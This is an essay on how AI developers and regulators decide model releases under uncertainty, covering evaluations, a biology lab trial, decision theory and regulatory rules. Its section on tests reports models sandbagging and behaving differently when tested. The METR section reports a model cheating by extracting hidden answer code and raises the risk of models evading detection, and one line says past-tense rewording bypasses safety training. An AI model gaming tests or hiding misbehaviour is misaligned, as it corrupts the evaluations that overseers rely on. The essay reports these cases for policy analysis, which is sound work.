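# Deciding on AI model releases when the evidence is incomplete

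## Why is the evidence incomplete when a model is ready for release?

AI companies release new models every few months, and each time somebody has to decide who may use the new model and on what terms. The hardest decisions concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time and can write, program, analyse images and operate software for a user. Before a release, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user could get it to do. The results inform the decision but leave large questions open, such as whether the model would help an amateur make a virus, or whether it will behave in an office as it did in the test. Some of these questions take longer to answer than the time available before launch, and others can be answered only by releasing the model.

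### What companies release, and who decides

A model usually reaches its users in steps. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it started with a limited set of organisations. It planned to add paying ChatGPT users, outside programmers, and customers of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services over the following days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries, sets out the release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The table follows that scale, with a row for internal use at the top.

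| Form of release | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff put the model to work inside the company | Everything, mostly out of public view |
| Hosted access | The public uses the model through one app or website | Monitor use, fix faults, switch the model off |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | Other firms' software sends requests to the model | The same |
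| Fine-tuning through an API | Customers train the model further for their own needs | The same, though customers now shape its behaviour |
| Open weights | Anyone downloads the trained parameters, runs them and alters them | Publish updates that users may ignore |
| Fully open | Anyone also gets the data and code, with no limits on use | The same as for open weights |

Companies' internal use of their own models is easy to overlook. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe models that already do AI research, generate training data and test other models inside the companies that built them. Anthropic's staff, for example, widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its development. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company that speeds up its research with its best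 system is already determining which models the public will get, and when.

How far a model spreads depends on more than the form of its release. Open weights are of little use to someone without the computers to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates release (which components are available) from access (whether people have the computing resources and the skill to use them).

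The developer usually decides whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues found no established pre-release check on a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Governments mostly ask developers for information. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how the developer has used the model and expects to use it. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts about internal use a company should report.

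Sites that host models and firms that adapt them also make smaller decisions of their own. GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for downloading models, can remove a model, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use it. A firm that builds a product on an open-weight model makes its own release decision when it offers the product to customers, and the product inherits any flaws in the original model.

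### What tests before release miss

A score measures only what testers managed to get a model to do, which can be far less than the model is capable of. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that gives a model its task and carries out its moves), which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still reached 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

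The difference between the two scores matters little for puzzle games, but it would matter a great deal if the test measured how well a model could break into computer networks. A developer who released the model because of the lower score would discover the mistake when the first attacker used a better harness. The higher score doesn't show the limit of the model's abilities either, because a test on which a model gets nearly everything right can't measure how much more it can do.

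A model's performance in tests before release also does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Simply rewording a harmful request in the past tense has also been enough to get round a model's safety training.

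A newer problem is that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. In experiments, some models have also performed worse when tested than they do otherwise, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore be safe, or may have recognised the test, and evaluators cannot tell which from the result alone.

Other effects can't be reproduced in a laboratory. Apps that offer an AI companion have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show growing loneliness and less social contact. Nobody could have measured that share before the apps had users. Effects on jobs or on schoolchildren's habits of thought can't be measured in advance either, because they depend on how employers, schools and other people respond once a technology is widely used.

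The developer knows what data went into the model, which safety problems came up during training and how the internal tests went, but regulators and outside researchers often know none of this. There are legitimate reasons for this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security. Outsiders cannot repeat the work to find out for themselves, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have internal systems that are more capable than any the public can use.

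### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Models change quickly, which is a problem even for a well-funded study with good access. The largest trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory illustrates this and several of the other difficulties. It addresses the worry that a chatbot could coach an untrained person through the steps of making a virus. Models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but those tests don't measure hands-on laboratory skill.

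Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

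The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is very little evidence either way. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. At the actual rates, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

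The more detailed results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a reduction of about a quarter and an increase to more than two and a half times the chance without AI.

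Someone deciding on a release may infer that models of mid-2025, used by novices with four hours of training in their use, probably did not raise success on a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6 times. They may also infer that benchmark scores probably overstated the practical help these people got. Treating the result as an upper limit on the danger would be a worse mistake than concluding that the models gave no help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. More practised users, or better software around the models, might have done better. The trial also does not show that a novice could carry out a whole project, since participants worked on the steps as separate tasks and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. However, the models ran without the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) that can protect a public version,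 so the public might get less help than the participants did.

The study's age is another limitation. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they did most of the work with older models. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Anyone who applies its results to a model released in autumn 2026 is relying on measurements of systems more than a year older.

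### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

More participants would have narrowed the interval in the biology trial. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the uncertainty came mostly from a question of scoring. METR, a nonprofit research group that measures the abilities of AI models, sets them more than a hundred software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. (As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes, this is not how long the model can run without stopping.)

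In its June 2026 evaluation of one model, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

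None of the three numbers is right for every purpose. A customer who wants to know whether the model will do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what a model could bring about by any available means has reason to take the exploits seriously, though finding a hole in a test is a different skill from finishing a week of engineering, and 270 hours is a poor estimate of either. METR considered none of the numbers robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not allow fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

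OpenAI's control over what METR could publish affects how much weight outsiders can put on METR's conclusion. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public material, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

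METR was also somewhat reassured because OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour and reported it. METR writes that it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to escape detection. A test before release cannot determine whether it has, unless the testers have deep access to the company's internal systems.

### The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's dilemma

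Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects comes slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, harm from AI may come first.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technologies in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution.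 By the time the pollution was obvious, decades later, so much else depended on the car that changing it was difficult.

Collingridge thought better forecasting could not solve the problem. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes come to light quickly, do little harm while they last and are cheap to undo. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much of it is worth paying for. He argues that prediction comes in degrees, and that with most technologies we are somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

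For AI models, Croy's objection seems right about how much a developer should give up to keep control of a model, but weaker about which kind of release keeps that control. A developer needs no forecast of harm to know that it can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall published weights. It does need some estimate of what could go wrong to decide how much delay or lost revenue to accept in order to keep the ability to switch the model off.

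### Missing facts and conflicting values

A larger trial with current models could narrow the interval that Hong and colleagues found. Better harnesses, closer access to company systems, and studies after release would fill other gaps. But research can't establish how much added risk is acceptable. Help with cell culture that is useful to a would-be attacker is also useful to a biology student, and Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how much help to novices counts as meaningful.

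The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) leaves policymakers to decide how to balance opportunities and risks. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge saw choosing which technologies to pursue as also choosing between competing visions of what technology is for, a part of his work that later writers tend to neglect.

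The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. Two officials can accept the same interval, 0.74 to 2.62, and still decide differently, because one gives more weight to a small chance of an epidemic and the other to the research that a restriction would delay. Both may ask for more evidence, so it helps to ask each of them which result would change their mind. If no plausible result would, another trial will not bring them closer to agreement.

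## When is it better to wait for evidence than to release and learn?

A developer with even a rough estimate of the danger can answer Croy's question of how much to give up for flexibility. The answer depends mostly on whether the developer can undo the release and whether the missing evidence would arrive without it.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary. A developer has a model that is dangerous with probability 0.1. Releasing it does 100 units of good if it is safe and 600 units of harm if it is dangerous, and the developer cannot take it back, as with open weights. On average, releasing now is worth 90 − 60 = 30, which is better than never releasing, which is worth zero.

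Suppose the developer could run a perfect test before release, but waiting for the result would lose a tenth of the benefits. It would then release the model only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. The delay gives up 9 in benefits and avoids an expected loss of 60. With these stakes, waiting for the perfect test is better than an irreversible release whenever the probability of danger is above about 1.6%.

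A hosted model is different because the developer can switch it off. If the developer notices the danger and withdraws the model after a tenth of the harm has happened, releasing now is worth 90 − 6 = 84, slightly more than waiting for the perfect test. Being able to reverse a release therefore favours releasing over waiting, but the case for release depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices the harm. If more than 15% of the harm happens before the withdrawal, waiting for the perfect test is better.

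Real tests misclassify some models. Suppose the test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and wrongly stops a tenth of the safe ones. The safe models that pass add 72.9 to the expected value of waiting, and the dangerous ones that pass subtract 60(1 − *s*), so waiting is worth 72.9 − 60(1 − *s*). This is more than the 30 from irreversible release now only if *s* exceeds 0.285. Waiting is worth 42.9 if the test catches half of the dangerous models, but only 24.9 if it catches a fifth.

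A test that flagged only a tenth of dangerous models would provide no information, since it also flags a tenth of safe ones. A developer who waited for it and acted on its results would lose 11.1 and end up with 18.9. Weak tests are also a concern in practice, as the biology trial with novices showed. But the threshold is only 0.285, so a test that misses most dangerous models can still be worth waiting for when a release is irreversible and the possible harm is several times the benefit.

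### Option value and the value of information

Economists first worked out this argument for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of a natural area when people would later learn more about what it would destroy. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value, and then choose the plan with the higher total, make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

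Developers undervalue waiting when they assume they would learn nothing in the meantime. Adding the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, corrects this error. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines it as the value of waiting when information will arrive, minus the value of waiting when it will not. In the invented example, a developer who waited and then released without a test would get 81 − 60 = 21. With the perfect test, the developer gets 81, so the option value is 81 − 21 = 60.

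Releasing now can be the better choice even when the option value is above zero, and Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note partly to clear up confusion on this point. If the probability of danger is 0.01 instead of 0.1, releasing now is worth 93 and waiting for the perfect test is worth 89.1, so the developer should release even though the option value is still 6. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for business investment that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

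The value of information, which differs slightly from the option value, measures how much better the whole decision turns out with the evidence than without it. In the original example it is 81 − 30 = 51, because without the test the developer would have released at once instead of waiting without evidence. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two quantities are distinct, although the value of information sets a bound on the option value. The test is not worth running if it costs more than 51 on top of the delay.

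The OECD, in a text on cost-benefit analysis, names three conditions for an option value to exist: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms that choose between deploying AI, piloting it and waiting. Drawing on earlier management research, it cautions that a firm has a real option only if it has a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision still to make. This matters for the 84 in the example. A company may be technically able to withdraw a hosted model but reluctant to do it once thousands of businesses depend on the model. If the worst of the harm happens in the first few days, withdrawing the model after that would do little to reduce it.

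Waiting can also do permanent damage. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers a case where a very capable AI system could help defend people against bioweapons or hostile AI, so delay leaves them exposed for longer. In the invented example, waiting for the perfect test beats irreversible release by 51. If the delay added more than 51 in expected harm from other sources, the developer should release.

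### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning as time passes

The invented example concerns one model and one decision. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should take up a new technology that might be harmful. Each sector can stay with an old technology or move to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which every sector still using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

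A sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is the product of four things: the current probability that the technology is dangerous, the yearly chance of the disaster if it is, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the total value of what it would then lose. The probability that the technology is dangerous falls as time passes, so adoption becomes worthwhile in more sectors, starting with the least dangerous uses and ending with the most dangerous. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

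Acemoglu and Lensman's less intuitive result is that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because people who misuse it are misusing that capability.
2. In a stuck sector the damage exceeds the output, so the sector's net loss grows at the same rate as the technology.
3. To add up the losses of all later years, the economist discounts them, at 4% a year in the calibration. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year adds up to 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, it adds up to 500.
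4. Adopting a year earlier, by contrast, brings only one extra year of gains. Most of the value of a fast-growing technology lies in later years, and a sector that adopts late still gets those.

Faster growth also gives a reason to adopt sooner, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one earlier and the yearly gain from adopting it rises. This can outweigh the opposing effect for a while, but not in the long run.

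An illustrative example in the 2023 working paper by Acemoglu and Lensman starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and assumes that any disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

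Those figures are not forecasts. The 20% probability of danger is the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser misuses. The slow pace follows largely from the slow learning, since on these assumptions 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of danger only from 20% to about 8%.

The effect of growth also depends on another strong assumption, that a stuck sector stays stuck forever. If it could be freed after ten years, the same arithmetic would give totals of about 9.3 and 9.9 instead of 71 and 500, and faster growth would add little to the loss. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation or something else prevented misuse. The published version, unlike the working paper, states the growth result only for large damages.

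### What has to happen during the wait

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge arrives simply because time passes, but in practice somebody has to produce it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how productively it does so.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a related conclusion by modelling when people alive today should want AI far more capable than any human. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the best delay is usually months or a few years. A long delay is worthwhile only if safety research moves at an intermediate pace, because very fast progress soon lowers the risk, and waiting achieves nothing if there is almost no progress.

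Bostrom's tolerance for risk depends on a debatable choice to count only the interests of existing people, most of whom will die within decades unless such AI extends their lives. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much less risk, but the point about the rate of progress does not depend on that choice. Anyone proposing a pause should say what people will find out or build during it.

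### Gans: learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and gets a different answer. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls the alternative, in which evidence arrives without any use, "lab learning", and describes Acemoglu and Lensman's model as an example.

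Suppose the developer in the invented example is deciding about two equal periods, and the chance of danger is now 0.2. One period of use is then worth 80 − 120 = −40, so a developer who could learn nothing would never release. But if the first period reveals whether the model is dangerous, and the developer can withdraw it, the second period is worth 80 and the two together are worth 40. The developer should therefore release in order to learn, despite expecting a loss in the first period. If a laboratory could discover the same thing during that period, waiting would be better still, because the total would be 0 + 80 = 80. If the developer could not withdraw the model, it would lose 40 in each period.

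The table gives Gans's results for the first period, relative to a world where nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less; no change for pessimists |

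Learning through use does not always favour speed. If adoption cannot be undone, even an optimist should hold back, because the evidence could arrive too late to act on. Gans's argument is strongest where the developer can withdraw the product and the early harm is tolerable. Gans's model has a second period whatever happens in the first, which poorly describes risks such as an engineered epidemic, where the first bad outcome may be most of the harm. It also assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period. But the effects of companion apps on loneliness may take years to show, and other causes of loneliness change at the same time.

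Gans argues that laboratory results carry over well when the thing being tested works the same way in the world, as with drugs or building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. A chatbot may make school assessment harder and demotivate students at first, yet give them new ways to learn later, and a short trial would find only the early harm. A later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), extends the assumption that people learn about harms through use to rival technologies, where people learn about the harms of the one they use but not the other.

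### Which harms appear only in use

Environmental economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s. Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, and critics replied that sometimes only development produces it. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that this strengthens the case for some development, but thought such cases were less common than the critics supposed. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann argued that the uncertainty in most conservation disputes was about what would be lost, and that research could reduce it without development.

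The risks of a single AI model divide in the same way. Researchers can study whether a model helps novices grow cells by having them use it in a laboratory, but its effects on jobs and loneliness appear only after release. Whether Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model or Gans's is the better guide therefore depends on the particular risk. A developer could reasonably wait for evidence on biological misuse while accepting that it will learn about effects on schools only after release. Neither economic model offers much reassurance about a harm that is irreversible and becomes visible only through use.

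Even where use is necessary for learning, the amount of use matters. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the critics' model assumed any development, however small, would yield all the information. If that is roughly true of an AI model, a small trial is enough, and the need to learn is no reason for a full launch. But a small trial will miss rare harms that appear only among millions of users.

### Decisions without a probability

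All these calculations need a probability of danger. For a new kind of model, one expert might defend 0.01 and another 0.3, and neither may have data that would persuade the other. Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probability is disputed like this. The next table returns to the invented example in its original, one-period form and adds a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. The figures for that test are averages over its errors.

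| Choice | Result if the model is safe | Result if it is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Release irreversibly | 100 | −600 | 600 |
| Release, and withdraw after a tenth of the harm | 100 | −60 | 60 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait for the 80% test | 81 | −120 | 120 |

Under a worst-case rule, the developer compares the worst result of each choice and picks the least bad. If the perfect test is available, the developer waits for it, because the worst result is zero, the same as for never releasing, and waiting gains 90 if the model is safe. Without the perfect test, the developer never releases. A better but still imperfect test doesn't change this, because even one that catches 99% of dangerous models leaves an average loss of 6 if the model is dangerous.

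A regret rule also counts missed benefits. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result that any choice would have brought in the same circumstances, and the developer picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. If the perfect test is available, the developer again waits. Without it, the developer releases the model and stands ready to withdraw it, because the largest regret is then 60, compared with 100 for shelving a safe model. This rule's own weakness is that its answer can depend on how large a harm someone thought to include in the table. If the harm were above 1,000 instead of 600, the tenth that occurs before withdrawal would exceed 100, and the developer would never release.

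Robust decision making is mainly a way of searching. Analysts test each choice under many combinations of assumptions, find the combinations in which it fails, and prefer a choice that does tolerably well in most of them. In the example, they might let the probability of danger range from 0.01 to 0.3. Releasing with the power to withdraw then has a positive average value across that range, provided that the developer acts before about 39% of the harm has happened. The two experts can accept that result while still disagreeing about the probability, and go on to ask how quickly the developer would notice the harm, which somebody can investigate. But the analysts had to choose the range, and an expert who insists on 0.6 would reopen the disagreement about probabilities.

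The usual objection to worst-case rules is that they can forbid everything. For almost any new technology, somebody can describe a disaster that no realistic amount of testing would rule out. Applied consistently, such a rule also forbids withholding the technology. In the table, never releasing has a result of zero, but the worst case of withholding a model might be an epidemic that the model would have helped to stop. When the worst case of both choices is a catastrophe, the rule no longer protects anyone, and people who appeal to it tend to consider only one of the two.

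I think the objection is decisive against a worst-case rule that takes in every conceivable outcome, and much weaker against a narrower one.

 

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives an example of the narrower kind of worst-case analysis. Its model includes learning both from the passage of time and from use. The regulator assigns a probability to the technology being harmful, but does not know what the firm will learn or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. It therefore chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across those possibilities, which is to limit how fast the firm can expand the technology and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. The regulator does not ban the technology, because it assumes the worst only about the firm's knowledge and motives and still relies on its own probability of harm.

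In Gan's model, a regulator wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay, without knowing how productive safety research is. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the final AI model's risk without protection is about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that risk almost six times, which takes at least 17 months at the assumed productivity, even if it gets all the computing power. Development may last at most 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as assumed, and in practice more, because development needs computing power too. A regulator who cannot rule out lower productivity has to give up one of the two promises.

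## How can a regulator set limits when developers know more than it does?

The regulator in Gan's model did not know how productive safety research would be. AI regulators also face developers who learn about a model's dangers while building and selling it, and who have reasons to withhold what they learn. Even when the developer and the regulator know the same facts, the developer will tend to take more risk than society would want, because it collects the revenue from a release while most of any harm falls on other people.

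Regulators and developers often also disagree about the facts. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the estimates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100. Three results in economic theory suggest that a regulator in this position should limit how far the developer may go rather than rely on charging it for the harm.

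### Why liability and taxes can fail

Economists usually recommend dealing with harm to third parties by making whoever causes it pay. The developer can pay for actual damage afterwards (liability) or pay a tax in advance equal to the damage the regulator expects. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that liability works perfectly in its model if the developer and society hold the same beliefs, because the developer then weighs the same costs and benefits as society.

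Liability can fail to deter a developer that thinks its model is less likely to be dangerous than the regulator does. In an invented example, users will pay 100 units for access to a model for one period, and if the model is dangerous, other people lose 700. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, so it expects a full release to cause a net loss of 250. Developer A puts the chance at 10%. Under full liability, A expects to earn 100 and pay 70 in damages, so it releases the model to everyone.

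Now suppose there is a second period of the same length, and the developer can run a trial in the first. The trial's chance of revealing whether the model is dangerous is the square root of the share of users it covers, so a trial on 1% of users has a 10% chance and a trial on 4% has a 20% chance. If the trial shows that the model is safe, everyone gets it in the second period. On the regulator's estimate, the best trial covers 1% of users, which causes 2.5 in expected net harm and brings 5 in expected later benefits. The table shows what share of users two developers would choose under different rules. Developer B puts the chance of danger at 40%.

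| Rule for the trial | Developer A (10%) | Developer B (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 100% of users | 2.8% |
| Tax equal to the harm the regulator expects (350 for a full release, less in proportion for a trial) | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Higher tax (550 for a full release) | 1% | 0.4% |
| Ceiling of 1% of users | 1% | 1% |

The tax of 350 charges both developers the right amount for each trial user, but their trials are still too large. An optimist expects the trial to show that the model is safe, and so values the trial more. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator could correct the tax for this if it knew what each developer believed. Asking them doesn't help, since developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less.

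The two failures differ greatly in size. On the regulator's estimate, the 1% trial is worth 2.5. Developer A's larger trial under the tax of 350 is still worth 0.9, but its full release under liability loses 200. An advance tax is therefore a tolerable substitute for a ceiling here, while liability alone is disastrous when the developer is confident. The result applies only to taxes charged at a constant rate per user. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the efficient trial would work as well as a ceiling, but it would in effect be one.

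Another weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a court could collect at most 150, even a developer who agreed with the regulator about the danger would expect to pay only 75, and would release the model. Harm can also be hard to trace to a particular model. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate liability policies, which suggests that insurers also find the risk hard to price.

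The argument against liability depends on whose beliefs are more accurate. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and treat both sides' beliefs as fixed, so the regulator never takes a developer's confidence as evidence. But if a developer is confident because it has tested the model thoroughly, liability has the advantage of leaving the decision to the party that knows more. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability does well when developers have much better information, disagree little with the regulator and actually have to pay. It is hard, though, for a regulator to tell whether a developer's confidence is well founded or wishful thinking.

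### A trial first, then a decision on wide release

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator permits full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and otherwise sets a maximum number of trial users. It chooses the number at which the value of the information from one more user equals the expected net harm of giving that user access. In the second stage, everyone sees the results of the trial, and the regulator either approves wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

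The regulator can set a ceiling on the trial's size without knowing what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and bears only a small part of the harm, so each wants a larger trial than the regulator does and runs the largest one allowed. A developer much more worried than the regulator might stop short of the ceiling, and a ceiling could not make that trial larger. The regulator also does not need to commit in advance to a second-stage decision, since it does what looks best once the results are in.

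Developers in the model sometimes run trials even without regulation, if they would suffer from the harm themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues see a real example in Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026. But unregulated developers choose trials that are too large.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first few trial users always provide a lot of information for their number, so their formula recommends some trial however dangerous the AI model looks. This is reasonable for fraud or political polarisation, where the harm grows with the number of users, but not for help with biological weapons, where one trial user could cause the whole harm. They also leave out the fixed costs of a trial, and note that with such costs some AI models should get neither a trial nor a release. If even the first release cannot be undone, a trial has no purpose in their analysis, and the regulator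 permits or forbids the release on present evidence.

The two-stage rule also needs a trial whose results the regulator can see. If only the developer can read the logs, the regulator will know little more at the second stage than it did at the first.

### Weak optimism and the hard quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper deals with a developer who is the only one to see the evidence. The developer raises the level of a technology, which could mean the size of its models or how widely people use them, and cannot lower it again. The developer learns about the dangers as the level rises. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result across all these possibilities.

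Under the best rule, the developer pays a fixed fee at the start, pays nothing more up to a certain level of development, and must then stop completely. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this limit a hard quota. The fee transfers the developer's expected gain to the public. It doesn't affect later decisions because it is the same however far the developer goes.

If the regulator adds no further charge below the quota, society benefits from the developer's private knowledge. The developer is more eager to continue than society is, so if it discovers something bad enough to make it stop, society would want it to stop too. A charge on each further step might lead the developer to stop to save money when society would prefer it to continue.

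The quota addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next step brings the developer and society a gain of 1 each if the technology is safe, but a loss of 1 for the developer and 9 for society if it is dangerous. The developer will continue if it thinks the technology is more than 50% likely to be safe, while society would want at least 90%. A developer at 70% is weakly optimistic, because it would continue when society, with the same evidence, would stop. With a developer at 95%, society would want to continue too, but a regulator cannot tell the two developers apart from outside.

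A developer can stay weakly optimistic for a long time if the danger is a rare disaster, because each month without one makes it slightly more confident. In the worst case, it is always just confident enough to take the next step, but never confident enough for that step to be justified for society. If each step halves the chance that a dangerous technology has gone unnoticed but triples the harm it would do, the expected harm grows by half with every step. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without regulation such losses can grow without limit, and a constant tax per step may not prevent this. A tax that rises steeply enough prevents it, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

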